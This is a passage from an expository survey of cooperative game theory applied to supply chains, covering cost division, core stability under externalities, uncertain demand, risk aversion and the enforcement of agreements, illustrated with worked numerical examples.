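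If the organisation divides its costs by the Shapley value, each buyer does at least as well by handing over all its products as by any other choice, whatever the others do. The reason is similar to that for sharing leftover stock. The organisation can always buy a product from the intermediary at the price the buyer would have paid alone, so handing the product over never costs any group more than leaving it out. A buyer can work this out without knowing the other buyers' costs or needs.

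A rule can give each buyer a reason to take part even when no stable division exists. In one of the paper's examples, three buyers need the same product. An intermediary charges each of them 4, and the manufacturer charges 5 for an order by one or two buyers and 9 for an order by all three. Under the Shapley value each buyer pays 3, less than the 4 it would pay by withdrawing its product. But any two buyers pay 6 between them and could order together for 5, so every pair has a reason to leave, and the core is empty.

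Hezarkhani and colleagues also show what goes wrong if the organisation deals only with manufacturers and leaves purchases from intermediaries to the buyers. Suppose buyer 1 needs products a and b, and buyer 2 needs only a. An intermediary charges a buyer 9 for one product and 16 for both, while a manufacturer charges 10 for one buyer's order and 15 for a joint order. The cheapest plan is to order a jointly and get b from the intermediary, which costs 24 in total.

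Buyer 1 will join the order for a only if its share is at most 7, since it could get both products from the intermediary for 16 and b alone costs 9. If buyer 2 were the one that needed b, the same limit would apply to its share. The organisation cannot tell these two cases apart, because in both it sees only two buyers who want a. It would therefore need a single division of the 15 in which neither buyer pays more than 7, which is impossible because the two shares would total at most 14. No rule works in every case unless the organisation also handles purchases from intermediaries.

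### Bargaining procedures that lead to a cooperative solution

These models are part of a wider effort in game theory, often called the Nash programme, to find rules under which self-interested players reach a cooperative solution. Some results concern the core directly. Hezarkhani and colleagues mention work by Özen and colleagues on retailers who share warehouses. In that work, the core matches the payoffs from *strong* Nash equilibria, where no group can gain by changing its members' choices together.

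A recent example leads to the Shapley value instead. Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Pricing Mechanisms for Surplus Division*, study players who have to choose one of several options together and can pay one another. Imagine two firms choosing a site for a shared warehouse:

| Site | Value to firm 1 | Value to firm 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near firm 1 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
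| Halfway | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Near firm 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Firm 1 sets a price for each site, and the prices must add up to zero. Firm 2 can accept the prices, choose a site and pay firm 1 that site's price, or reject them and choose a site without paying.

Firm 2 can get 9 by rejecting firm 1's offer. Firm 1 therefore sets a price of −2 on the halfway site, meaning it pays firm 2 to choose that site, and a price of 1 on each of the others. Firm 2 accepts, chooses the halfway site and gets 9. Firm 1 gets 5, its marginal contribution of 14 − 9. If firm 2 moved first, firm 1 would get 10 and firm 2 would get 4. When a coin toss decides the order, firm 1 gets 7.5 on average and firm 2 gets 6.5, which is the Shapley value. In another version, the firms bid over who goes first and receive the same amounts for certain.

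The right to reject matters a great deal because, without it, firm 1 could set prices of −4, 1 and 3. Firm 2 would then get 6, the average of its three values, at any site, and firm 1 would keep 8. Funaki and colleagues observe that an arbitrator who chooses between such procedures is in effect choosing how to divide the gain.

The procedure always leads to the option with the highest total value, with any number of players, but not to the core. In this game a firm's stand-alone value is what it would get if it could pick the site by itself. These values are 10 and 9, and no division of 14 can cover both. The result depends on the players knowing one another's values and being able to make payments of any size. Funaki and colleagues note that limited budgets could bring back inefficient choices.

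*String-averaging bargaining in solidarity cooperative games* (2026) describes an earlier scheme by Wu in which the players repeatedly correct a proposed division. If the core is non-empty, the proposals converge to a division in the core. However, a firm that a correction left worse off would need some reason to accept it.

### Payment and delivery

The firms in all these models can only set fees, choose orders, offer stock or name prices, so the equilibria cover only those moves. No firm in the models can refuse to pay what it owes or to deliver what it promised.

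In the sourcing network, the suppliers promise to make their capacity available. Supplier 1 collects its fee of 5 before the buyer orders and then sells at its own cost of 9 per unit, so it earns nothing more by delivering. If another customer offered 9.2 for each of its 9 units, it would gain 1.8 by breaking its promise, and the buyer would lose 5. Collecting the fee after delivery would only shift the risk to the supplier, because the buyer could take the goods and refuse to pay the fee.

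Retailers who share stock have to hand over part of the price of a unit they have already sold, and those who share deliveries have to pay for goods that have already arrived. Both arrangements assume that the retailers will pay. Anupindi and colleagues make this assumption explicit for contracts that divide the gain from shared stock according to its expected value. The retailers must sign a long-term contract that they cannot renege on, whatever demand turns out to be.

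## What if a breakaway group's profit depends on what the other firms do?

The value function v(S) assigns a group of firms one number, regardless of what the firms outside it do. One number is enough for retailers who pool stock but serve separate cities, because two of them earn the same from a joint pool whether or not the others form one. It is not enough when firms sell to the same customers or compete for a scarce resource. For example, if two competitors merge and raise their prices, some of their customers switch to a third firm, whose profit rises without any change in its own behavior.

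Abe and Funaki (2018) explain in *The Unbinding Core for Coalitional Form Games* that the usual value function avoids uncertainty about what the other firms will do by assuming the worst outcome for the breakaway group. Leng and Parlar made the same assumption for the manufacturer that could benefit from shared sales data without taking part.

### Values that depend on the whole arrangement

A *partition* sorts all the firms into separate groups. Three firms can be partitioned in five ways: all together, all separate, or one of three pairs with the third firm alone. A game in *partition-function form*, which Thrall and Lucas introduced in 1963, assigns each group S a value V(S, π) for every partition π that contains S. If that value changes when the other firms regroup, there is an *externality between coalitions*. The externality is positive if S gains when other firms merge and negative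 if S loses.

Suppose three identical firms can earn the following profits:

| Arrangement | Profit |
|---|---|
| All three together | 15 |
| A pair and a lone firm | 8 for the pair, 6 for the lone firm |
| All separate | 4 each |

A pair always earns 8, because only one firm is left outside it. A lone firm earns 4 or 6, depending on what the other two do. To define the core, we have to assume how the others will respond when a group leaves. Three assumptions are common:

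- **Alpha:** the others do whatever hurts the group most, even at their own expense.
- **Gamma:** the others split into single firms.
- **Delta:** the others stay together as one group.

Under gamma, a lone firm can expect 4 and a pair 8. Splitting the full coalition's profit of 15 equally gives each firm 5 and each pair 10, so no firm or pair gains by leaving. The core contains every division of the 15 that gives each firm between 4 and 7. Under delta, a lone firm can expect 6. Keeping all three firms from leaving would therefore take at least 18, which is more than the coalition earns, so the core is empty.

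The table is not enough to determine the values under alpha, because the other firms might be able to harm a group in ways that would never be profitable for them. If any firm could flood the market and wipe out everyone's profit, every group of one or two firms would have a value of zero. Any division of the 15 that gave no firm a negative payment would then be in the core, even one that gave a single firm the full amount.

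A firm may also be unsure how the others will respond if it leaves. In *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) let each group assign probabilities to the arrangements the others might form. If a lone firm thinks the other two will stay together with probability p, it expects to earn 4 + 2p, so it accepts 5 as long as p is at most one half. For larger numbers of identical firms, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos show that an equal split can remain stable if groups think it increasingly unlikely that the others will combine into a few large groups. They justify this assumption by the difficulty of coordinating many firms. The beliefs do not have to be correct, so a firm might stay only because it misjudges what the others would do.

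### Which response is plausible?

Chan (2024), in *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts*, rejects alpha for competing firms because the threats it assumes are not credible. A firm that flooded the market to punish a rival would destroy its own profit too.

Chan instead calculates each group's profit from ordinary competition between groups. Suppose three firms make the same product at a cost of 2 per unit, and the price is 10 minus the total quantity they sell. Each group chooses its quantity to maximise its own profit. With k groups, each group earns 64/(k + 1)². Three separate firms therefore earn 4 each. If two firms form a pair, the pair earns 7.11 in total and the third firm also earns 7.11. All three together earn a total of 16.

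Gamma gives a stable division here, since an equal split pays each firm 5.33 and each pair 10.67. Under delta no division is stable, because each firm expects 7.11 from leaving, so the three would need 21.33 to stay together and they earn only 16. But if one firm leaves, the other two earn 7.11 in total as a pair and 8 if they separate, so gamma is the better prediction in this example.

Chan proves that when firms compete on quantity and have constant unit costs, which may differ, the core under gamma is never empty. Under delta it is empty if there are at least three firms with nearly equal costs, or if there are enough firms. If the firms compete on price instead, there is no externality, even though they still compete for the same customers. The group with the cheapest producer takes the whole market and charges the unit cost of its cheapest outside rival. Each group's profit is the same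 however the other firms group themselves, so one profit figure per group is enough to describe the game.

The remaining firms do not always gain by separating. In *Cores of games with positive externalities*, Chander (2010) discusses an example by Eric Maskin in which three players, a, b and c, can produce something that benefits them all. Together they earn 24. If only two cooperate, b and c earn 14, and the other two pairs earn 12 and 13. A player who stays out earns 9 if the other two cooperate and nothing if they do not. In Maskin's bargaining procedure, a stays out and earns 9, while b and c cooperate and get 10 and 4. The total is 23, one less than all three could earn together.

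This outcome requires player a to commit to staying out. Chander assumes instead that the players can try again whenever they all end up separate. If b and c expect 8 each from full cooperation, they will disband and wait rather than settle for 14 as a pair. Player a then earns nothing by staying out, and all three eventually cooperate. Chander proves that if the core under gamma is non-empty and the players use a division from it, this procedure leads to the grand coalition.

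The proof assumes that firms lose nothing by waiting. If b and c had to give up 14 in one season to gain 2 in each later season, they would need seven more seasons to break even.

Gamma also has a contractual interpretation, which Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme (2025), in *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities*, trace to Hart and Kurz. Hart and Kurz argued in 1983 that an agreement among all members of a group lapses when some of them withdraw. Firms could write this into a contract, but the remaining firms could then sign a new one if they would earn more together.

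### A supplier and two competing manufacturers

*Partition-form Cooperative Games in Two-Echelon Supply Chains* (Wadhwa, Walunj and Kavitha, 2024) studies a supplier and two manufacturers that sell to the same customers. The supplier, or the group that contains it, sets prices first, and any manufacturers outside that group respond. This supplier earns money from its sales to independent manufacturers, whereas the supplier in the earlier distribution model had a stand-alone value of zero.

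If the manufacturers charge p₁ and p₂, demand for the first one's product is

d₁ − αp₁ + εαp₂.

Here d₁ is the size of the first manufacturer's market, and α measures how strongly customers react to price. Some customers leave the second manufacturer because of its price, and ε is the share of them who buy from the first instead. Wadhwa and colleagues concentrate on an essential product that customers will buy from either manufacturer, so α is close to zero and ε is close to 1. They assume that a group thinking of leaving expects the other firms to arrange themselves in the way that is worst for the group.

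The grand coalition is unstable in this case, mainly because of the assumption that the manufacturers, once merged, sell a single product with demand d₁ + d₂ − αp. Customers who reject its price have no competing product to buy, so they leave the market. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that the lack of choice might discourage customers and lead them to buy other kinds of product.

The assumption has a very large effect. Suppose the two manufacturers are the same size, ε is 0.9 and costs are negligible. If the supplier and one manufacturer form a partnership and compete against the other manufacturer, the model's formulas give the partnership 78 times the lone manufacturer's profit. A coalition of all three firms would earn only 16 times that profit.

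In practice, a company that owned both manufacturers could keep both products on sale. Together with the supplier, it would earn 80, slightly more than the 79 that the three firms earn when the supplier pairs with one manufacturer and the other stays alone. The core would still be empty in this example, even without the assumption about mergers. The supplier could earn 78 with either manufacturer, and the two manufacturers could earn 20 together if they also kept both products. Satisfying all three pairs would require (78 + 78 + 20)/2 = 88, but the three firms earn only 80 together.

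In the original model, only the partnership between the supplier and the larger manufacturer can be stable, and only if that manufacturer's market is more than 1 + √2 (about 2.41) times the size of the smaller manufacturer's. The limit exists because the manufacturers could work together without the supplier, or the supplier could switch to the smaller manufacturer.

Suppose the larger market is three times the size of the smaller, and 1 again stands for the smaller manufacturer's profit when it competes alone. The two manufacturers could earn 16 together, so the larger one must get at least 15 from its partnership with the supplier. If the supplier switched to the smaller manufacturer, that pair would earn 16 less than the present pair. They have no reason to switch as long as the larger manufacturer gets no more than 17. Any share from 15 to 17 therefore prevents both the manufacturers'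 partnership and the supplier's switch.

If the larger market is only twice the size of the smaller one, then by the same calculation the larger manufacturer must get at least 8 but no more than 7. No arrangement of the three firms is stable, and Wadhwa and colleagues expect the firms to keep changing partners.

The larger manufacturer earns little profit even in a stable partnership. When its market is three times the size of its rival's and ε is 0.9, it gets 15 to 17 of the pair's total profit of 322. Its size makes the partnership stable, but the supplier takes nearly all the profit because it can play the two manufacturers off against each other.

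These results may not apply to luxury goods or to products with loyal customers. Wadhwa and Kavitha (2026) write in *What should the encroaching supplier do?* that extending the analysis to non-essential products "remains an open problem". They calculate what a supplier and its partner manufacturer earn against an outside manufacturer for a wider range of products. If customers are very loyal, both manufacturers make a profit. If the product is essential, the partners may charge the outsider so much for materials that it only breaks even, or they may close one of the two manufacturers. A study of stability would need to use these profits as the coalitions' values.

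### Firms that share a scarce resource

*On the effects of a common-pool resource on cooperation among firms* (Gutiérrez, Llorca and colleagues, 2016) adds a shared resource to Owen's production games. Firms own some of their inputs but must buy another, such as water or carbon dioxide quotas, from an outside manager with a limited supply. A group's profit then depends on how much the other groups buy.

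In one example, firm 1 has 4 units of input A and 1 of input B, and firm 2 has 1 of A and 4 of B. A product that combines one unit of each input needs 1 unit of water, and a product made from one unit of a single input needs 2. Each firm alone makes one combined product and three single-input products, so each needs 7 units of water. Together they make five combined products and need 5 units in total.

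If exactly 5 units are available, full cooperation ends the shortage. Gutiérrez and colleagues prove that the core is non-empty whenever there is enough of the resource for the grand coalition's best plan. This holds even if each breakaway group expects to get all it wants, up to the total supply.

Otherwise, even a slight shortage can empty the core. In another example, three firms together want 10⅓ units of a resource but only 10 are available, which reduces their joint profit from 31 to 30. The three pairs could earn 22, 13 and 25.2. Each firm belongs to two pairs, so satisfying every pair takes half the sum of these profits, 30.1, which is 0.1 more than the three firms earn together. If the firms split into smaller groups, every group can get as much of the resource as it wants, so there is no externality. The core is empty because only the grand coalition runs short.

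Expectations matter again when smaller groups also run short. In a third example, 50 units are available and three firms acting alone want 20, 20 and 25. If each firm expects to get what it wants, their expected profits are 720, 920 and 1,150. These add up to 2,790, but the firms can earn only 2,300 together, so the core is empty. If a firm that leaves instead expects the others to take all they want first, a firm that wants 20 can count on only 5. With such cautious expectations, a severe shortage can keep the firms together when a mild one would not. Gutiérrez and colleagues prove that, under these expectations, the core is non-empty whenever the resource is too scarce for the grand coalition's plan and the firms' separate demands add up to at least the available supply.

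### Looking more than one move ahead

The core accounts for only one departure at a time. Under *farsighted stability*, a firm also considers the moves its departure would set off, and leaves only if it expects to be better off at the end. In 2006, Sošić applied this idea to retailers who share leftover stock. Sošić found that the coalition of all retailers is stable under the Shapley value if they look far enough ahead, even though that allocation may lie outside the core.

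*Stability and Allocation in a Three-player Game* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2012) gives an example of why a firm might stay even though leaving would earn it more at first. Three firms earn 1 each alone and 8 together. Firms 1 and 2 can earn 6 as a pair, and either of them can form a pair with firm 3 that earns 5. Suppose firms 1, 2 and 3 receive 3, 3.5 and 1.5 of the 8. Firms 1 and 3 together receive 4.5, but they could earn 5 by leaving as a pair.

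But firm 2 would then be alone with a profit of 1, so it could offer firm 1 up to 5 to come back and be no worse off. Firm 3 could offer at most 4, because it can earn 1 alone. Firm 1 would go to firm 2, and firm 3 would end up with 1 instead of 1.5. A farsighted firm 3 therefore has no reason to start the process.

A division in the core can also be unstable if firms look ahead. In another example from Wu and colleagues, the firms again earn 1 each alone, but 7 together. Firms 1 and 2 can earn 5 as a pair, and either of them can earn 3 with firm 3. The division 1.2, 3.9 and 1.9 is in the core. (The paper has 4.9 for firm 2, but the total would then be 8.) If firm 1 leaves, firms 2 and 3 can compete to work with it. Firm 3 can offer it 2 and still keep the 1 it would earn alone. Firm 2 has to offer at least as much, so firm 1 gets more than 1.2. This reasoning assumes that the three firms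 will not reunite, even though they would earn 7 together and only 6 if firms 1 and 2 paired up and firm 3 worked alone.

### Customers are not players

The core protects only the firms in the game. In the first example, with a supplier and a retailer, customers also gained from cooperation because removing the double margin lowered the price from 8 to 6. When competitors cooperate, the extra profit may come from their customers.

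When the three firms that compete on quantity act separately, the price is 4 and they earn 12 in total. Together they raise the price to 6 and earn 16. Their cost per unit stays the same, so the gain of 4 comes entirely from selling less at a higher price. Customers lose 10, of which 8 is the extra 2 they pay on each of the four units they still buy, and 2 is the benefit they lose on the two units they no longer buy. The equal split of the 16 is in the core under gamma, but the agreement is a cartel. Chander concludes from a similar model that the firms will act as a monopolist "unless prevented by law".

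European Union law draws this distinction for firms that buy together. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, except some that bring benefits and pass a fair share of them on to consumers. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission considers joint purchasing unlikely to create market power if the members' combined share is no more than 15 per cent in both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. A larger share does not make the arrangement illegal, but it does mean the effects need closer examination. The Commission treats a buyer cartel, in which firms agree among themselves on the prices they will pay but deal with the supplier separately, much more strictly.

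A coalition of all the retailers in one market would far exceed the 15 per cent limit. Even if the law allowed them to combine their orders, it would not allow them to fix their retail prices. So v(N) should include their savings on purchases but not any gain from charging customers more. For the three firms in the example, this would reduce v(N) from 16 to 12, the total they already earn separately, and leave no gain to divide.

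## Does the division stay stable once demand is known?

When retailers pool stock, v(S) is an expected profit, so a core division gives no group a reason to leave before the season starts. But the retailers divide the actual profit at the end of the season, when they know how much demand each of them had, and some may wish they had traded alone.

In the pooling example, three retailers each have an even chance of 10 customers or none, buy units at 1 and sell them at 3. Together they stock 20 units. Suppose only retailer 1 turns out to have customers. The group sells 10 units and earns 30 − 20 = 10. Retailer 1 alone would have stocked 10 units and earned 20. A pair that included retailer 1 would also have stocked 10 units and earned 20. Retailers 2 and 3 as a pair would have sold nothing and lost 10.

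To satisfy every pair, a division of the 10 needs x₁ + x₂ ≥ 20, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 20 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ −10. Adding these gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 30, but twice the group's profit is only 20. No division works, and the same is true of most other outcomes:

| Retailers with customers | Probability | Joint profit | Least that would satisfy every group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | −20 | −15 |
| One | 3/8 | 10 | 15 |
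| Two | 3/8 | 40 | 40 |
| Three | 1/8 | 40 | 60 |

The core of the actual profits is therefore empty in five seasons out of eight. The core of the expected profits is non-empty because different groups have the strongest claims in different seasons. Averaged over all outcomes, their claims can all be met from the 21.25 that the three retailers expect to earn together.

### What a retailer can still do

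Once the pool has bought its stock, a retailer can no longer place its own order, but it can refuse to share. Suppose each of the three retailers has paid for a third of the 20 units and keeps them in its own shop, and all have agreed to split the revenue equally. Retailer 1's customers bring in 30, of which it would keep 10. If it instead sold only its own 6⅔ units and kept the money, it would get 20. The pool survives only if retailer 1 committed itself before it saw its demand, or if it expects to lose more in later seasons than it would gain now by refusing to share.

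Some core divisions require larger transfers. Under the dual prices, retailer 1 receives 3 for each of its 10 customers, or 30, in a season when the group earns only 10. Someone has to advance the other 20 and recover it in better seasons, such as one when all three retailers have customers. The group then earns 40, and the retailers receive nothing under the dual prices.

In an intermediate stage, each retailer knows its own demand but not the others'. Doan and Nguyen mention work by Ieong and Shoham that defines a separate core for each stage: *ex ante*, before anyone has private information; *ex interim*, when each player has some; and *ex post*, when everything is known. A retailer that learned before ordering that it would have 10 customers could be sure of earning 20 alone, while an equal split of the pool's profit would give it 10.83 on average.

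### When the retailers don't know how their demands are related

Doan and Nguyen study retailers who know the joint demand within clusters, such as shops in the same area, but not how demand is related across clusters. The retailers choose an order and fix the percentage of the profit that each will receive. A group has a reason to leave if it could expect to earn more by itself under at least one demand distribution that fits what the retailers know.

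The test for a non-empty core resembles the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. For each group, the test divides what the group could earn by what the full coalition would earn, using the distribution that makes this fraction largest. A core division exists if and only if, for some order, no balancing weights make the weighted sum of these fractions greater than 1.

In the pooling example, the retailers can't guarantee a stable division if they know only that each has an even chance of 10 customers. Whatever percentages they choose, some pair gets at most two-thirds of the profit. Exactly one member of that pair might have customers each season. The pair could then earn 20 by itself, but all three together could expect at most 25, so the pair's share would be at most 16.67.

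Knowing part of the joint distribution may not be enough to guarantee a stable division. In an example from Doan and Nguyen, two retailers divide a fixed number of customers between them, and nobody knows how the third retailer's demand relates to theirs. At a price of 3 and a unit cost of 1, each pair could claim at least 75 per cent of the profit under some distribution. The three pairs' shares would then have to total at least 225 per cent, but they always total 200 per cent because each retailer belongs to two pairs. There is always, however, an order and a division that give no single retailer a reason to leave alone.

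When the core is non-empty, the coalition must order exactly the sum of what the clusters would order separately. This quantity is optimal for the worst-case distribution, under which pooling between clusters brings no benefit. The coalition is therefore protected against every possible distribution, but it gives up the savings that a smaller joint order would bring if the clusters' demands offset each other.

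Doan and Nguyen compared this approach with assuming that the clusters' demands are independent. In simulations with ten retailers in two clusters, the robust division left the most dissatisfied group better off in the worst case but slightly worse off on average. Calculating it took about 12 seconds for each of the 1,024 groups, or more than three hours in total.

### Firms that dislike risk

Even when a division is stable for every possible demand distribution, its stability is judged by expected profits, so a risk-averse firm may refuse it because of the losses it could bring. Ryzák and Černý (2024), in *Stochastic cooperative games of risk averse players and application to multiple newsvendors*, require a division to satisfy risk-averse firms without knowing how risk-averse they are.

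They use *second-order stochastic dominance*. One uncertain payment dominates another if every risk-averse decision-maker would find it at least as good. In the *stochastic-dominance core*, each group's payment dominates the profit it could earn alone. A firm's payment can consist of a fixed amount dᵢ plus a share rᵢ of any difference between the actual and the expected profit:

xᵢ = dᵢ + rᵢ(actual profit − expected profit).

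If every group's profit has a normal distribution, this core is non-empty exactly when the firms can do both of the following:

- divide the expected profit so that every group gets at least what it could expect alone, which is the ordinary core condition;
- divide the risk so that every group bears no more than it would alone. If σ(S) is the standard deviation of a group's profit, the shares rᵢ of its members must add up to at most σ(S)/σ(N).

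Suppose each firm expects to earn 20 alone, each pair 70 and all three together 120. An equal split of 40 each is in the ordinary core. But if each pair's profit has a standard deviation of 15 and the full coalition's has one of 30, a stable division can give each pair at most half of the full coalition's risk. The three pairs' shares of the risk would then add up to at most 1.5. They must add up to 2, because each firm belongs to two pairs, so the stochastic-dominance core is empty.

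The requirement is strict because it must hold even for firms that are extremely averse to risk. A firm that could earn a guaranteed amount on its own cannot bear any of the risk, however much the others pay it. If every firm has such an alternative, no division of a normally distributed profit meets the requirement.

A newsvendor's profit is not normally distributed, because it cannot exceed what the newsvendor earns by selling out. For newsvendors, Ryzák and Černý assume that each group's demand has a uniform distribution and that firms receive fixed percentages of the profit. Their two conditions then simplify to requiring that each group's percentage give it an expected profit and a lowest possible profit at least as high as those it could get alone. The uniform assumption is restrictive because the sum of two independent uniform demands is not uniform.

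In the pooling example, no division of the lowest possible profit is stable. If nobody has customers, the three retailers together lose 20, and however they divide the loss, some pair must bear at least two-thirds of it, or 13.33. That pair would do better on its own, because a pair alone never loses more than 10.

A smaller order would solve this. Ryzák and Černý assume that each group orders the quantity that maximizes expected profit, which is 20 units for the three retailers. If the three ordered 15 units and split the profit equally, a pair would lose 10 one-eighth of the time, earn 10 three-eighths of the time and earn 20 half of the time. On its own, the pair would lose 10 a quarter of the time and earn 20 otherwise. Its expected profit is 12.5 either way, but staying is less risky, so any risk-averse pair would be at least as content to stay as to leave. The smaller order would reduce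 the three retailers' total expected profit by 2.5.

### How likely is the division to hold?

Sakr and colleagues apply a similar idea to actual outcomes in their model of a network operator and service providers that jointly pay for equipment. The *robust core* contains the percentage divisions that satisfy every group however revenues turn out:

v(N) × (sum of yᵢ over S) ≥ v(S) for every group S and every outcome,

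where yᵢ is firm i's share of the profit. Sakr and colleagues take the definition from Doan and Nguyen but consider it too strict for investors, who always accept some risk. They instead look for a division that satisfies every group in a large proportion of the outcomes.

In the pooling example, this probability is at most one-eighth. The actual profits have a core only when exactly two retailers have customers, and the only division in the core then gives those two retailers 20 each and the third nothing. A fixed set of percentages can produce this division for only one of the three possible pairs.

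The investment model can give better results, because no group can earn anything without the operator. Sakr and colleagues start from a core division of expected profit and calculate how far each provider's revenue can stray from its average before some group might do better alone. Call this threshold δ. If provider i's total revenue has standard deviation σᵢ, the probability of stability is at least

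Π [1 − min(σᵢ²/δ², 1)],

where the product runs over the providers. With two providers and standard deviations of one-third of δ, this is (1 − 1/9)², or about 79 per cent.

The threshold depends on how much more each group gets than it could expect alone. If the operator takes everything, as in the division used to prove the core non-empty, the service providers have no such margin, so the threshold is zero. The formula assumes that the providers' revenues are independent, so it does not cover a recession that hits all of them.

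In the numerical results, the guaranteed probability reached 100 per cent when the providers were of similar size, even with very uncertain revenue. When a provider's revenues rise and fall together over time, the guaranteed probability may be close to zero, although the true probability could be much higher. For such cases, Sakr and colleagues calculate a minimum probability that the investment makes a profit. If the expected profit is twice its standard deviation, that minimum is 80 per cent. This is a weaker guarantee than stability, because a profitable investment can still leave a group worse off than it would have been alone.

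### Demand known only as a range

Sometimes firms can say how low or high demand might be but cannot attach probabilities. Gonçalves-Dosantos, Meca and Ozcan (2025), in *Cost allocations in interval inventory situations*, study firms that regularly reorder a product and save money by ordering together. Each order has a fixed cost a, whatever its size. A firm that would do best to order m times a year spends 2am a year on ordering and storage. A group that orders jointly spends

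c(S) = 2a√(Σ mᵢ²).

If demand is uncertain, each mᵢ is a range, and so is each group's cost. A division in the *interval core* assigns every firm a range of payments. The low ends add up to the lowest total cost and the high ends to the highest, and no group pays more at either end than it would alone. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues prove that this core is never empty. Charging firms in proportion to mᵢ² gives a division in the core when the ranges meet a technical condition.

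In one of their examples, a = 1 and three firms would order 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4 times a year. Their joint cost is between 7.48 and 10.77:

| Firm | Cost alone | Payment in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 4 | 0.53 to 1.49 |
| 2 | 4 to 6 | 2.14 to 3.34 |
| 3 | 6 to 8 | 4.81 to 5.94 |

Payments taken from the ranges do not add up to the actual cost when some firms have low demand and others high. If firm 1 is at its low end and the other two are at their high ends, the corresponding payments total 9.82, but the actual cost is 10.20. The firms can avoid this shortfall by agreeing on the formula and applying it to the actual figures. The payments then cover the cost, and no group pays more than it would alone, whatever the demands are.

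This guarantee is much stronger than any the three newsvendors have, but it depends on when the firms order. The model gives each group the best order size for whatever demand occurs, as if it knew demand in advance. A newsvendor has to order before knowing demand and may be left with unsold stock. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues apply their method to perfume stocks at seven Spanish airports, using passenger figures from 2023. If the shops had to order before they knew how many passengers would come, the guarantee would no longer follow.

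### When past payments affect later profits

Firms that cooperate for many seasons can offset a bad season with a better one later. But how they divide this season's profit may also change what they can earn next season. Lehrer and Scarsini (2018), in *On the Core of Dynamic Cooperative Games*, give the example of firms that maintain their equipment out of their last payment. In one version of their formula, a firm that received nothing keeps 81 per cent of its productivity, while one that received 1 keeps 90 per cent. Firms in the example are also more productive in a larger group because they share know-how.

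Lehrer and Scarsini define three kinds of core for such games, all of which value later profits less than immediate ones.

The *fair core* compares a group's payments over time with the sum of what it could have earned in each season's game. This comparison leaves out what would happen if the group left, and a wasteful division can pass it. Suppose a group of firms earns 1 together and nothing otherwise, and an unequal division would stop them from ever earning anything again. Giving the whole 1 to one firm still passes, because no smaller group could have earned anything.

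The *stable core* requires that no group could do better, at any time, by leaving and running its own affairs from then on. This can hold even if the core of every season's game is empty. In the earlier example where pairs earn 80 and all three firms earn 100, an equal split gives each pair 66.67. Suppose a pair that left would earn 80 in its first season but only 40 in each later season, because it had lost the third firm's know-how. The pair would stay if it valued each season's profit at least a third as much as the previous season's.

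A threat to leave may not be credible if the departing group would itself break up. Three firms might threaten to leave a larger coalition because they could earn 100 together, but if any two of them could then earn 80, they would have no stable way to divide the 100. The *credible core* therefore requires a plan that specifies what each firm would receive after any sequence of departures. The plan must be stable at every point, including for groups that have already left.

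Lehrer and Scarsini prove that a plan passes if and only if no group could gain by leaving, choosing its own division for one season, and then following the plan. This makes a plan much easier to check, since there is no need to consider long sequences of departures. But the requirement is demanding, because no complete plan can pass if some group that might leave could never find a stable division, even if that group would never leave.

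The model assumes that a group that leaves can never return, which makes leaving less attractive than it may be in practice. It also leaves out chance, because past payments alone determine the next season's game. Lehrer and Scarsini leave open the case where both past payments and chance matter. In a 2007 paper they review, Predtetchinski let chance alone select each period's game and found conditions under which some division gives no group a reason to leave at any stage. His model is closer to the situation of retailers who face new, random demand every season.

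## Does a non-empty core mean that no outside enforcement is needed?

Every version of the core so far compares what a group receives with what it could earn by leaving. Some readers conclude that a non-empty core makes outside enforcement unnecessary. In its strongest form, their argument is that all the firms will agree to a core division because no firm or group can do better on its own. They will then keep to the agreement without a court having to make them, because leaving would only cost them money.

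A proof that a division is in the core shows that no group gains by leaving, provided that the values v(S) are right. It doesn't show that the firms will keep to the agreement. A firm that wants more than its share can sign, let the others do what they promised and fail to do its own part. The values v(S) don't include what it would earn that way.

### What the papers assume about agreements

Cooperative game theorists usually assume that this problem is solved. Meca and Timmer, for instance, assume that coordination within a coalition "is achieved one way or another". Chan specifies that agreements in cooperative games "bind under external enforcement rather than self-enforcement", for example through contract law. An agreement is *self-enforcing* if each party wants to keep it even without outside compulsion.

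In their survey *Coalition Formation*, Ray and Vohra (2013) use a cartel to distinguish negotiation from enforcement. While the firms negotiate, each has to consider what the others would do if it stayed out. Once the cartel exists, each member may be tempted to depart from the agreed price. Ray and Vohra cover only the negotiation and "presume that the problem of enforcement is solved".

In their paper on chains with several suppliers, Guardiola and colleagues conclude from the non-empty core that "all firms in the chain are willing to cooperate". But in their model, each supplier signs a binding contract that guarantees each retailer goods up to a maximum quantity. The firms are therefore willing to join an arrangement in which some promises are already binding.

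### A core division that both firms would break

Suppose two distributors agree to stock spare parts for each other's customers. Stocking the parts costs a distributor 3 per season and earns its partner 6. Without the agreement, each distributor earns 5. If both keep it, each earns 5 + 6 − 3 = 8. The table gives firm 1's profit first:

| | Firm 2 keeps the agreement | Firm 2 breaks it |
|---|---|---|
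| Firm 1 keeps the agreement | 8, 8 | 2, 11 |
| Firm 1 breaks it | 11, 2 | 5, 5 |

In the cooperative game, v(1) = v(2) = 5 and v(12) = 16. The core contains every division of the 16 that gives each firm at least 5, including (8, 8).

Yet each firm earns more by breaking the agreement, whatever its partner does. If its partner keeps it, a firm earns 11 by breaking it and 8 by keeping it. If its partner breaks it, the firm earns 5 by breaking it too and 2 by keeping it. In this prisoner's dilemma, both firms therefore break the agreement and earn 5 each.

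The core does not account for the gain from breaking the agreement, because v(1) = 5 is what a firm earns after its partner has also stopped stocking parts. A firm that breaks its promise earns 11 because its partner is still keeping the agreement. If we used 11 as each firm's value alone, the two firms would need a total of 22 and the core would be empty.

Choosing a different core division does not help. A payment made before the season is the same whether or not the firms then stock the parts, so each firm still gains 3 by breaking its promise. A payment made after the season could depend on whether they stocked the parts, but then somebody has to make the firm pay it.

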